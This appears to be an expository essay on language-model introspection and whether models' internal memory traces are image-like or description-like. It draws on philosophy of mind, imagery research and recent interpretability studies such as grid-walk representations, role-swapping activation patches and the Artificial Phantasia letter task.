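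Singh and colleagues attribute models' reports of injections to a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about another representation, and that a simple rule could detect injections without one, such as a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspective access if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't just translate it into words.

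Part of this disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that models are unreliable about the cause of an unusual state, but the models may still be right that they are in one, since an instruction to be obsessed with bread also changes their activations. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without identifying their cause.

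The best-supported explanation for the yes-or-no reports is that the model detects an anomaly but has little access to its content. Much of the correct naming could be a side effect of the injection, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results show that information about the concept can remain after the injection ends. The experiments with disowned replies provide the best evidence that a past state can affect a later report, but they don't require the model to describe that state.

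People's reports about their own minds have similar problems. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. They also cite later work by Koriat, which suggests that people may judge their memory by familiarity instead of by access to the memory trace itself.

A model's description of what a memory is like is even weaker evidence. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper were "appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment could confirm that the model had detected and named the concept, but not that anything in it was vivid or like a picture. Lindsey had made the vector from the model's response to a written request, and descriptions of vivid images are common in training text. To test such a claim, researchers would have to change a trace's format without changing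 its content, then check whether the model's description changed too.

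## Are these representations images, descriptions or something else?

Whether a memory trace is like an image or a description depends on its structure and on how later processing uses it, not on how the system describes it. Philosophers and psychologists have debated the same question about human memory, and most of the tests we can apply to a language model come from that debate.

David Hume gave the classic image account in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as what we see and feel, and ideas, which he called "faint images" of impressions. On this view, remembering a red flower is having a weaker copy of the experience of seeing it. He thought memories were livelier than things we imagine and kept their parts in the original order. Hume admitted that we can't check the order, since nobody can bring back the past impression to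 compare it with the idea.

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether we need such copies. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933–34, he asks how somebody who hears the order "fetch me a red flower" knows which flower to pick. He accepted that people sometimes compare flowers with a red image in their mind, but they usually just look around and pick one. The image can't be necessary, because people can also obey an order to imagine a red patch. If they needed a red image to follow that order, they would have to imagine red before they could imagine red. So recognition doesn't require comparing things with a stored picture.

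### The imagery debate

In a 1978 experiment by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, people memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven places, including a hut and a well. They then pictured the map, concentrated on one place and moved their attention to another when they heard its name. The time this took rose linearly with the distance between the two places on the map. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found a similar pattern in 1971 when they asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Each additional 60 degrees of rotation added about a second to the response time.

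Kosslyn concluded that mental images are depictive. In a depictive representation, each part stands for a part of the object, and distances between the parts reflect distances in the object. This doesn't require a literal picture in the head. A computer, for example, stores a photograph as a list of numbers, and the list works as a picture if programs treat certain entries as neighbours.

Zenon Pylyshyn replied that people in these experiments were acting out what it would be like to see the map. They know that crossing a longer distance takes longer, even if they have never put it into words, so they wait longer before answering. This tacit knowledge could produce the results even if memory contained only propositions, such as "the hut is north of the well". In his own experiments, people judged the compass direction from one imagined place to another, and their response times did not increase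 with distance. He also observed that people forget meaningful parts of a scene rather than arbitrary pieces, like the torn-off corner of a photograph.

Brain imaging seemed to support Kosslyn. The primary visual cortex is laid out like a map, so neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring patches of cortex. In the 1990s, Kosslyn and others found activity there when people formed images with their eyes closed, and magnetic stimulation of the area slowed people on a task that used imagery. Pylyshyn objected that activity in a map-like area doesn't prove that imagery depends on the map's layout, and some patients with damage there still report images. According to *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), the debate largely ended in favour of pictures for most people, but research on people who report no mental images has reopened it.

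### Must a trace resemble the event?

In *Remembering* (1966), Charles Martin and Max Deutscher ask what connects a memory to the past. They imagine a painter who paints a farmyard he believes he has invented. His parents recognise it as one he saw as a child. They argue that he is remembering it, because seeing the farmyard left a trace that guided his painting. The trace must also be a "structural analogue" of the experience, so that differences in the experience correspond to differences in the trace. They compare it to the groove of a gramophone record, which varies as the music does without resembling it.

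This account is more permissive than Hume's. It fits a key-value cache fairly well, but it fits less well where many traces share the same connections. In *Representing the Past* (2016), Sarah Robins objected that if memories are distributed over one set of connections, no separate trace links a particular event to its later recall.

Hopfield's network suggests a partial answer. If the network in the example with two stored patterns, a and b, had stored only b, the damaged copy of a would have ended at the reverse of b. Recall of a therefore depended on having stored a, although a had no connections of its own. But the three-pattern network also settled on a blend that nobody had stored, and that blend depended on past patterns. A causal link to the past is therefore not enough for a memory of a particular event. The shared weights also don't provide the separate structural analogue that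 Martin and Deutscher required.

### A test for each format

Kosslyn's definition is the test for a picture-like representation, and the usual test for a sentence-like one comes from Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). A sentence-like representation has separable constituents that combine by rules, and the same constituent can appear in different combinations, so a system that can represent "The castle is older than the bridge" can also represent "The bridge is older than the castle". To pass either test, a representation must have structure that later processing uses.

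A single number in a model's residual stream passes neither test. We could apply the same rotation R to every vector in the stream and adjust the matrices that read and write it to compensate. The model would give the same output, apart from some details of normalisation, but each number would now be a mixture of the old ones. (Numbers inside a feed-forward layer are different, because the layer applies a function to each of them separately.)

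Directions do better, because researchers can rotate them along with everything else. If one direction carries "castle" and another carries "older", a model can add them, and a later layer can read either one. However, Šekrst and Geld describe the common hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions must then overlap, unlike the words of a printed sentence. Addition also loses information about which thing has which property:

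castle + older + bridge + younger = bridge + older + castle + younger

A model can avoid this by keeping "castle + older" and "bridge + younger" at separate positions.

Rotation also preserves the distances between vectors, since ‖Rx − Ry‖ = ‖x − y‖. Shepard and Susan Chipman used a similar idea in 1970, when they asked people to judge how alike the shapes of 15 American states were, first from the names alone and then from outlines. The two sets of judgements largely agreed. Shepard and Chipman proposed that the relations among mental representations of the states should mirror the relations among their shapes, though the representation of Colorado need not itself be rectangular. They called this correspondence second-order isomorphism.

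A condition on the relations among representations of different things is weaker than Kosslyn's condition, which concerns the parts of a single representation. But if each vector stands for a place, the whole set of vectors could be a map.

### Words arranged in a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested whether a language model forms such a map from text. They placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk on it, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. Llama-3.1-8B received only the sequence of words. As the sequence got longer, the model learned to predict valid next words.

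For each word, the researchers averaged its recent activations after layer 26, then plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. They also computed the Dirichlet energy,

E = the sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all neighbouring words i and j

which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

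*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and in this walk that word is always a valid neighbour. The grid shape could then be a by-product of the previous-token heads, which pass each word's information to the next position and so always mix a word with one of its neighbours.

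A row of four words, apple–bird–milk–sand, is enough to see how this works. Suppose their vectors start at right angles to each other with length 1, and we add to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

| Words | Steps apart | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, bird | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| bird, milk | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| apple, milk | 2 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| apple, sand | 3 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

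Across all six pairs, the new distances correlate at 0.97 with the number of steps. The arrangement of the vectors now resembles the row, although nothing uses it as a map. Arditi found the same effect with 16 random vectors and the full grid.

He also removed Llama's top 32 induction heads, which made its predictions much less accurate but left the grid shape visible. So the grid shape is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads damaged both the predictions and the grid. This explanation does not account for why the grid only becomes clear much later in the text, even though previous-token heads work from the start.

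Exact copying also can't explain everything models do on such tasks. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave each place on a grid four words instead of one and left certain word pairs out of the text. Gemma 2 still favoured the words that would complete those pairs over words from places that weren't neighbours. But the four words at each place had similar meanings, so the model might have copied what followed a similar word, without any map of the grid.

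Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue for both mechanisms. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words and found both shapes in Llama's activations, in directions at right angles. They consider this hard to explain by copying. The right angles are not evidence in themselves, because the method always produces them. Their numerical measure doesn't support the argument either, because it should fall as neighbours' vectors move closer together, but it rose from 0.785 with a short text to 0.828 with a long one. They also transferred a preference for one shape by patching the last position's activation in late layers, but by then that activation may already contain the predicted next word.

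Park and colleagues tested whether the model uses the distances by moving the last word's activation to another word's location along the two main directions. The top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They conclude that these directions have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions. If the directions also carry part of each word's identity, the change could instead have made induction heads look up the wrong word.

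*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use the arrangement for another task. The researchers gave four open models a random walk followed by examples of a rule that would be easy to apply with a map, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time, although some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates. The models even became unreliable at predicting the next step when a few formatting tokens separated the prediction from the walk, though the grid shape was just as clear in their activations. The researchers call the representations largely "inert" in these tasks.

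A model can use geometry of this kind, however. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026), a model labels a new picture by comparing it with labelled pictures in the prompt. Removing a low-dimensional arrangement of the pictures from the model's activations cut the share of attention heads that were more than 80% accurate at this task from 14.77% to 1.42%. Among induction heads, the share fell from 23.29% to 1.37%. Induction and geometry are therefore not always rival explanations, but nobody has yet shown that a model uses distances in the word grid as a person uses a map.

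### Names that can change places

The evidence for sentence-like structure is stronger. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the texts did not state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

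The researchers then took the activations for "Eve" from a text in which Eve is Daisy's daughter and put them in place of those for the first "Beth". If these activations had contained the fact that Eve's mother is Daisy, the model should have answered "Daisy". Instead, it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The name had changed, but its role in the family had not. In symbols, the activation for name n in role s is approximately

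a(n, s) ≈ f(n) + g(s)

Subtracting a name's activations in one role from its activations in another leaves only the difference between the roles. When the researchers added this difference to one name's activations and subtracted it from another's, the two names swapped roles. Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of labels between countries worked the same way.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the model gives each person a location on an overall map. In the original text, Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They took the activations for "Beth has daughter Carol" from another text, where Beth is Alice's mother and Carol is therefore Alice's sister (or Alice herself), and inserted them into the original. If these activations had located Carol relative to Alice, the model should have placed her in Alice's generation. It usually still made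 her Alice's granddaughter, so it had stored the two links separately and combined them when it needed the answer. Some conditions, mostly with family trees, did show signs of a location.

In a final experiment, Qin and colleagues changed a few values in the key-value cache and created a false memory that worked in only one direction. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but named Daisy as Beth's mother. A picture of a single family tree couldn't contain both answers, but separate records can. The researchers compare the arrangement to a classical symbol-processing system, but say the comparison is only approximate.

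### Where each kind of trace fits

The key-value cache is the trace most like a description, at least for short texts like these. It keeps words at separate positions, and researchers can swap a name or a role without disturbing the rest. It also resembles a picture in that its entries follow the order of the text. In the ferry example, though, it would depict the sentence, not the boat. Each entry also contains information from earlier words, so entries don't correspond neatly to single words.

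The running state of a recurrent model stores everything in the same numbers, so no part of it stands for a part of the text. It still has constituents of a kind. Linear attention adds up products of values and keys, which is the same operation that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing sentence structure in vectors. Each thing is multiplied by its role:

castle·olderᵀ + bridge·youngerᵀ ≠ bridge·olderᵀ + castle·youngerᵀ

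This keeps track of which constituent is older, unlike simple addition. But overlapping roles and gradual forgetting blur the constituents, so a real state resembles a description less as the text goes on.

The weights are the hardest representation to assign a format to. A model can use them to reproduce a passage word for word, but the passage isn't stored in a separate location within them. The weights also don't reliably behave like a store of sentences. Someone with a written note that Anya works at Meta can find her employer by looking for her name. Allen-Zhu and Li's models usually couldn't retrieve an employer from a name in this way unless the training data varied the wording.

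Embeddings in an outside store show second-order isomorphism well, meaning that the distances between them match how similar the inputs are. Programs use these distances whenever they search the store, whereas no one has shown that anything uses the distances in the word grid. But the vector for the ferry message has no known part that stands for the ferry or the date, and the failures of embedding models on long lists suggest that an embedding doesn't keep the items as separately usable parts. The words saved next to the vector are a description.

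A familiarity signal has too little structure to be an image or a description. It can be stronger or weaker, but it has no parts that correspond to the familiar person's name or face. It can still determine whether a model answers a question or refuses. This is close to Wittgenstein's flower example, since the model responds to a name as known without retrieving a copy to compare it with.

The exchanges of "spider" for "ant" and "France" for "China" suggest that the directions the Jacobian lens translates into words act like reusable constituents. But the lens shows no order or grammar, so the evidence supports something closer to a list of keywords than to a sentence. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences, but their grammar comes from the network that writes the description, so it isn't evidence that the activation has the same structure.

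### A third format, or the wrong question

Some philosophers think vectors need a category of their own. In *Compositionality* (1990), Tim van Gelder argued that a representation can have constituents without containing them as separate pieces, as a written sentence contains its words, if a reliable process can combine and recover them. He called this functional compositionality, and it describes the running state well. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric format in which distance represents similarity, which suits embeddings better. The two proposals describe different properties, so "vector" doesn't really name a single third format alongside images and descriptions.

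Fodor and his colleagues objected that if constituents exist only after a process extracts them, they can't explain the system's earlier behaviour. This objection seems weaker against language models, because attention heads and later layers extract the constituents during ordinary processing. The exchanges of names and roles show that the extracted content affects the answer.

A more radical view is that the question has no single answer. In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson argued that behavioural experiments can't distinguish images from propositions, because a theory can always make up for a different format by assuming a different process for reading it. A map and a list of distances can produce the same answers and response times if the process that reads the list is slower for longer distances. Anderson's argument is less of an obstacle with language models, because researchers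 can inspect and alter the process as well as the trace. But they still can't determine the format from a plot of vectors without evidence about how the model reads them.

A model trained only on text received no image of the ferry, so its trace can't be a faint copy of a visual impression in Hume's sense. The trace could still contain a map built from descriptions, as a reader can draw an island they have only read about. Models that also accept images have something closer to perception, but McCarty and Morales cite evidence that these models lose pictorial information early in the language network and convert it into a more linguistic form.

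## Can language models do tasks that people do with mental images?

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published a task that seems to require a mental picture. A person imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions don't mention an umbrella, and nobody should be able to recognise the shape before the last step. Psychologists have therefore argued that people must build the image first and then look at it to see what it resembles.

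But someone could also work out the answer in words. A D has a straight side on the left and a curve on the right, so a quarter turn to the left puts the straight side at the bottom and the curve on top. A J hanging from the middle of the straight side adds a stem with a hook. A dome with a hooked handle is probably an umbrella. This method requires knowing what letters and umbrellas look like, but not picturing them.

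### People who report no mental images

About 1 to 4% of people say they have no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia. They do almost as well as everyone else on many imagery tasks, including mental rotation, and they often say they use verbal strategies. So even in people, success on an imagery task is weak evidence of conscious mental images.

People with aphantasia may still have pictorial representations. Some researchers think they have unconscious images. Others distinguish object imagery, which represents how things look, from spatial imagery, which represents where things are, and suggest that aphantasia mainly affects object imagery. Some patients with brain damage have likewise lost their conscious images but kept their spatial reasoning.

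McCarty and Morales gave 100 people an extended version of the letter task and a standard questionnaire about the vividness of their mental images. Scores range from 16, for no imagery at all (aphantasia), to 80. People with more vivid images did not do better on the task (the correlation was −0.17 and not significant). The only participant who scored 16 had the fifth-best result. Of the seven who scored 75 or more, three did better than the median and four were in the bottom quarter. One person with aphantasia is very little evidence, and the questionnaire relies on self-report.

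### The artificial phantasia study

McCarty and Morales used 60 sets of instructions, 12 from the 1989 study and 48 new ones. In one new set, three small o's and a v form a shape that could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. Each person did 15 sets and heard the instructions aloud, so that printed letters wouldn't affect what they imagined. The models received the instructions as text.

Several answers can be reasonable, so 376 other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a drawing of the final shape. These raters gave high marks to literal answers such as "bd" for a b joined to a d, so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer and averaged their ratings with the other raters'.

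| | Average score (1 to 5) | p-value, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | 0.0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | < 0.0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | 0.0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o3, generating images as it went | 2.77 | 0.673 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | 0.441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | 0.590 |

With 18 comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so McCarty and Morales lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro pass this threshold. The paper lists o3 among the models that beat people, but o3 does not pass. The tests treat every answer as independent, even though each person gave 15 answers and most models answered the same 60 items more than once. The true p-values are therefore probably larger, which matters most for GPT-5, the closest of the three to the threshold.

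All the open models did worse than people. Qwen 3 had the lowest score of any model, 1.58. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer open models may do better.

People gave some version of "I don't know" 54 times, while no model did. The models may have gained a little by always guessing. But guessing can't explain the lead of the best models, because leaving out those 54 replies would raise the human average only to about 2.92, even if they all received the lowest score.

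### Three explanations

McCarty and Morales consider three ways a model might do the task. It might use only propositions learned from text, such as that a J has a hook. A model never trained on images should then be able to succeed. Or it might reason in propositions but use knowledge of shapes that people rarely write down, which it learned from images. Models trained on images should then do better than otherwise similar models without that training. Finally, it might build and change internal pictures. It should then be good at combining shapes into new pictures, and drawing the intermediate steps might help.

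The three models that beat people all accept images, so we can't tell from their success whether text alone would have been enough. Two versions of Qwen allow a more direct comparison. The version trained on images scored 1.99 and the text-only version scored 1.58, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.109). Both scores are also so low that we can learn little from them about how the best models do the task.

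Generating images lowered o3's score from 3.13 to 2.77, a difference that remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is slight evidence against the idea that the model uses internal pictures. However, o3 used a separate image generator, and such generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes. A person might also do worse if they had to rely on someone else's bad drawings.

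The best evidence for verbal reasoning is that GPT-5 scored higher when it reasoned for longer before answering. It scored 2.04 with the minimum amount of reasoning, 2.53 with a low amount, 2.97 with a medium amount and 3.35 with the most. A model that writes down where the straight side of the D has moved can read that sentence in the next step, so it doesn't need to keep a picture in its activations. But longer reasoning also gives a model more computation, which would probably help whatever format it used.

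McCarty and Morales conclude that some models can do the task by relying only on linguistic representations, but the scores alone can't establish that. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and a model might solve the task in a way the task's designers didn't foresee. For instance, it might guess the object from the parts without working out where they go. Two o's suggest glasses, and the answer to several items was glasses or binoculars.

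McCarty and Morales reply that circles can form a huge number of objects, and that some of their new items are very unusual, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a line and a D. This argues strongly against the models having memorised the answers, but less strongly against informed guessing. A useful control would be to keep the letters and scramble the turns and positions. A model that still answered "umbrella" would not be combining the shapes.

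Researchers could test the format itself by changing a model's activations halfway through the task, for example to reverse the direction in which the D has turned, and checking whether the final answer changes to match. This requires a model that is both open to inspection and good at the task, and none of the models in this study was both.

### What happens to a picture inside a model

McCarty and Morales claim that models lose pictorial information early in the language network, which goes further than the study they cite. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) gave three models simple scatter plots. In each model, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, an adapter converts them to a size the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the text.

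Linear probes could read the position of every point from the vision encoder with 100% accuracy. In the language layers, accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover, but it stayed fairly high in InternVL3. In LLaMA-3.2, it rose gradually through the layers but never reached 100%. So only one of the three models clearly fits the claim.

In another of their experiments, giving the models a list of the correct coordinates usually helped them answer simple questions, such as how far apart two points are. But it made them worse at judging correlations, clusters and other patterns in plots of 16 to 128 points. The list contained the same positions as the picture, so the models apparently got something from the picture that they couldn't easily get from the list. Alternatively, the long list of numbers may just have distracted them.

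Other studies suggest that the details of an image often remain in a model's activations but have little effect on its answer. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL 8B diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. The model identified the direction of an arrow correctly only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, yet probes could read the direction from its activations. The probes worked mainly at the words in the question that name the two shapes, which suggests that the model works out this relation when the text asks about it. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports that vision encoders keep much more detail of large grids of cells than the full models can write down.

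The information may also change from layer to layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about objects' outlines built up over the first 14 or 15 language layers and then fell steeply. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could read the relevant visual evidence from the middle layers of three models, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last layers. Many of the models' answers stayed the same no matter how much the researchers blurred the picture. *Sophon* (2026) found that spatial information reached the position where the model writes its answer but did not determine what it wrote.

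These results weaken the claim of early loss, but they do not support the idea that models form internal pictures, because a probe can read a position from vectors that are not arranged like a picture. The results also come from models that were given pictures, whereas the letter task gives the model only words.

### Training a model to think in image-like vectors

Some researchers have tried to give models something like mental images. Mirage, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine Mental Imagery*, lets a model insert a few vectors into its written reasoning without turning them into words or pixels. To train it, the researchers first made a helper image for each problem, such as a maze with the right path drawn in red arrows. They passed the image through the model's own vision encoder and averaged the resulting vectors into a small number, usually four. The first stage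 of training then minimised

L = L_visual + 0.1 × L_text

where L_visual is low when the model's own vectors point the same way as those from the helper image, and L_text is the usual error in predicting the next word. In the second stage, they dropped L_visual, so the vectors could change in any way that improved the text.

On maze planning, the vectors raised accuracy from 47% to 58% when the model wrote out its reasoning, and from 72% to 76% when it answered directly. The model did better with neither written reasoning nor vectors (72%) than with both (58%). On jigsaw puzzles and a test with real scenes, Mirage beat the best text-only method by only one percentage point.

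Yang and colleagues plotted the vectors and found them close to the vectors of real images and well apart from those of words. But a vector can resemble an image vector without affecting the answer. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, tested whether the vectors affect the answer in Mirage and three similar models. They removed the vectors, replaced them with vectors from another problem or shuffled them, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. In most cases the probability hardly changed, but it fell much more when they did the same to the written reasoning.

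This can happen because the training doesn't require the answers to depend on the vectors. L_visual rewards vectors that look right, and L_text rewards good answers. Mirage's gains can still be real. Luo and colleagues suggest that the vectors, whatever they contain, may help by giving the model extra steps of computation or by changing how it attends to the original picture.

Luo and colleagues then trained a model to make different predictions when it could not access its vectors. A second copy, which was given the right answer, guided its reasoning. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 59.7% to 62.4%. Interfering with the vectors now changed 29 to 37% of the final answers, compared with 15 to 17% before, and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The changed answers are not surprising, because the training directly rewards sensitivity to the vectors. The loss of accuracy is better evidence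 that the vectors contain something useful. Luo and colleagues claim only that the vectors carry information from the image that matters for the answer, not that the vectors are pictures.

### A benchmark for mental imagery

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on five kinds of puzzle that are easy to picture but hard to put into words. They include folding paper, rearranging the tiles of a photograph and Rush Hour, in which other cars must move to let a red one leave a car park. Gemini 3 did best overall, but at the hardest of the five levels of difficulty, every model scored at or below chance. The models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

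No visual method reliably improved on text alone. Models that drew intermediate pictures often did worse than related models that only wrote, partly because their drawing errors accumulated from step to step. Giving the models correct pictures of the steps raised their scores, but on most puzzles they still did not use the pictures well. A version of Mirage trained on Rush Hour did well at levels 2 and 3 but fell almost to chance at level 5. Its vectors added little compared with training on text alone.

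The models did much better when the researchers replaced the picture of the Rush Hour puzzle with text that gave the position, size and direction of every car. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then did about as well as five doctoral students who took the test. People would find the text version far harder than the picture, because they would have to calculate which cars collide. The models' good scores on the text version show that they can plan the moves from a description. Many models had trouble finding even one valid move in the picture and may have misread it before they began to plan, so their poor scores on that version don't show that they lack internal pictures.
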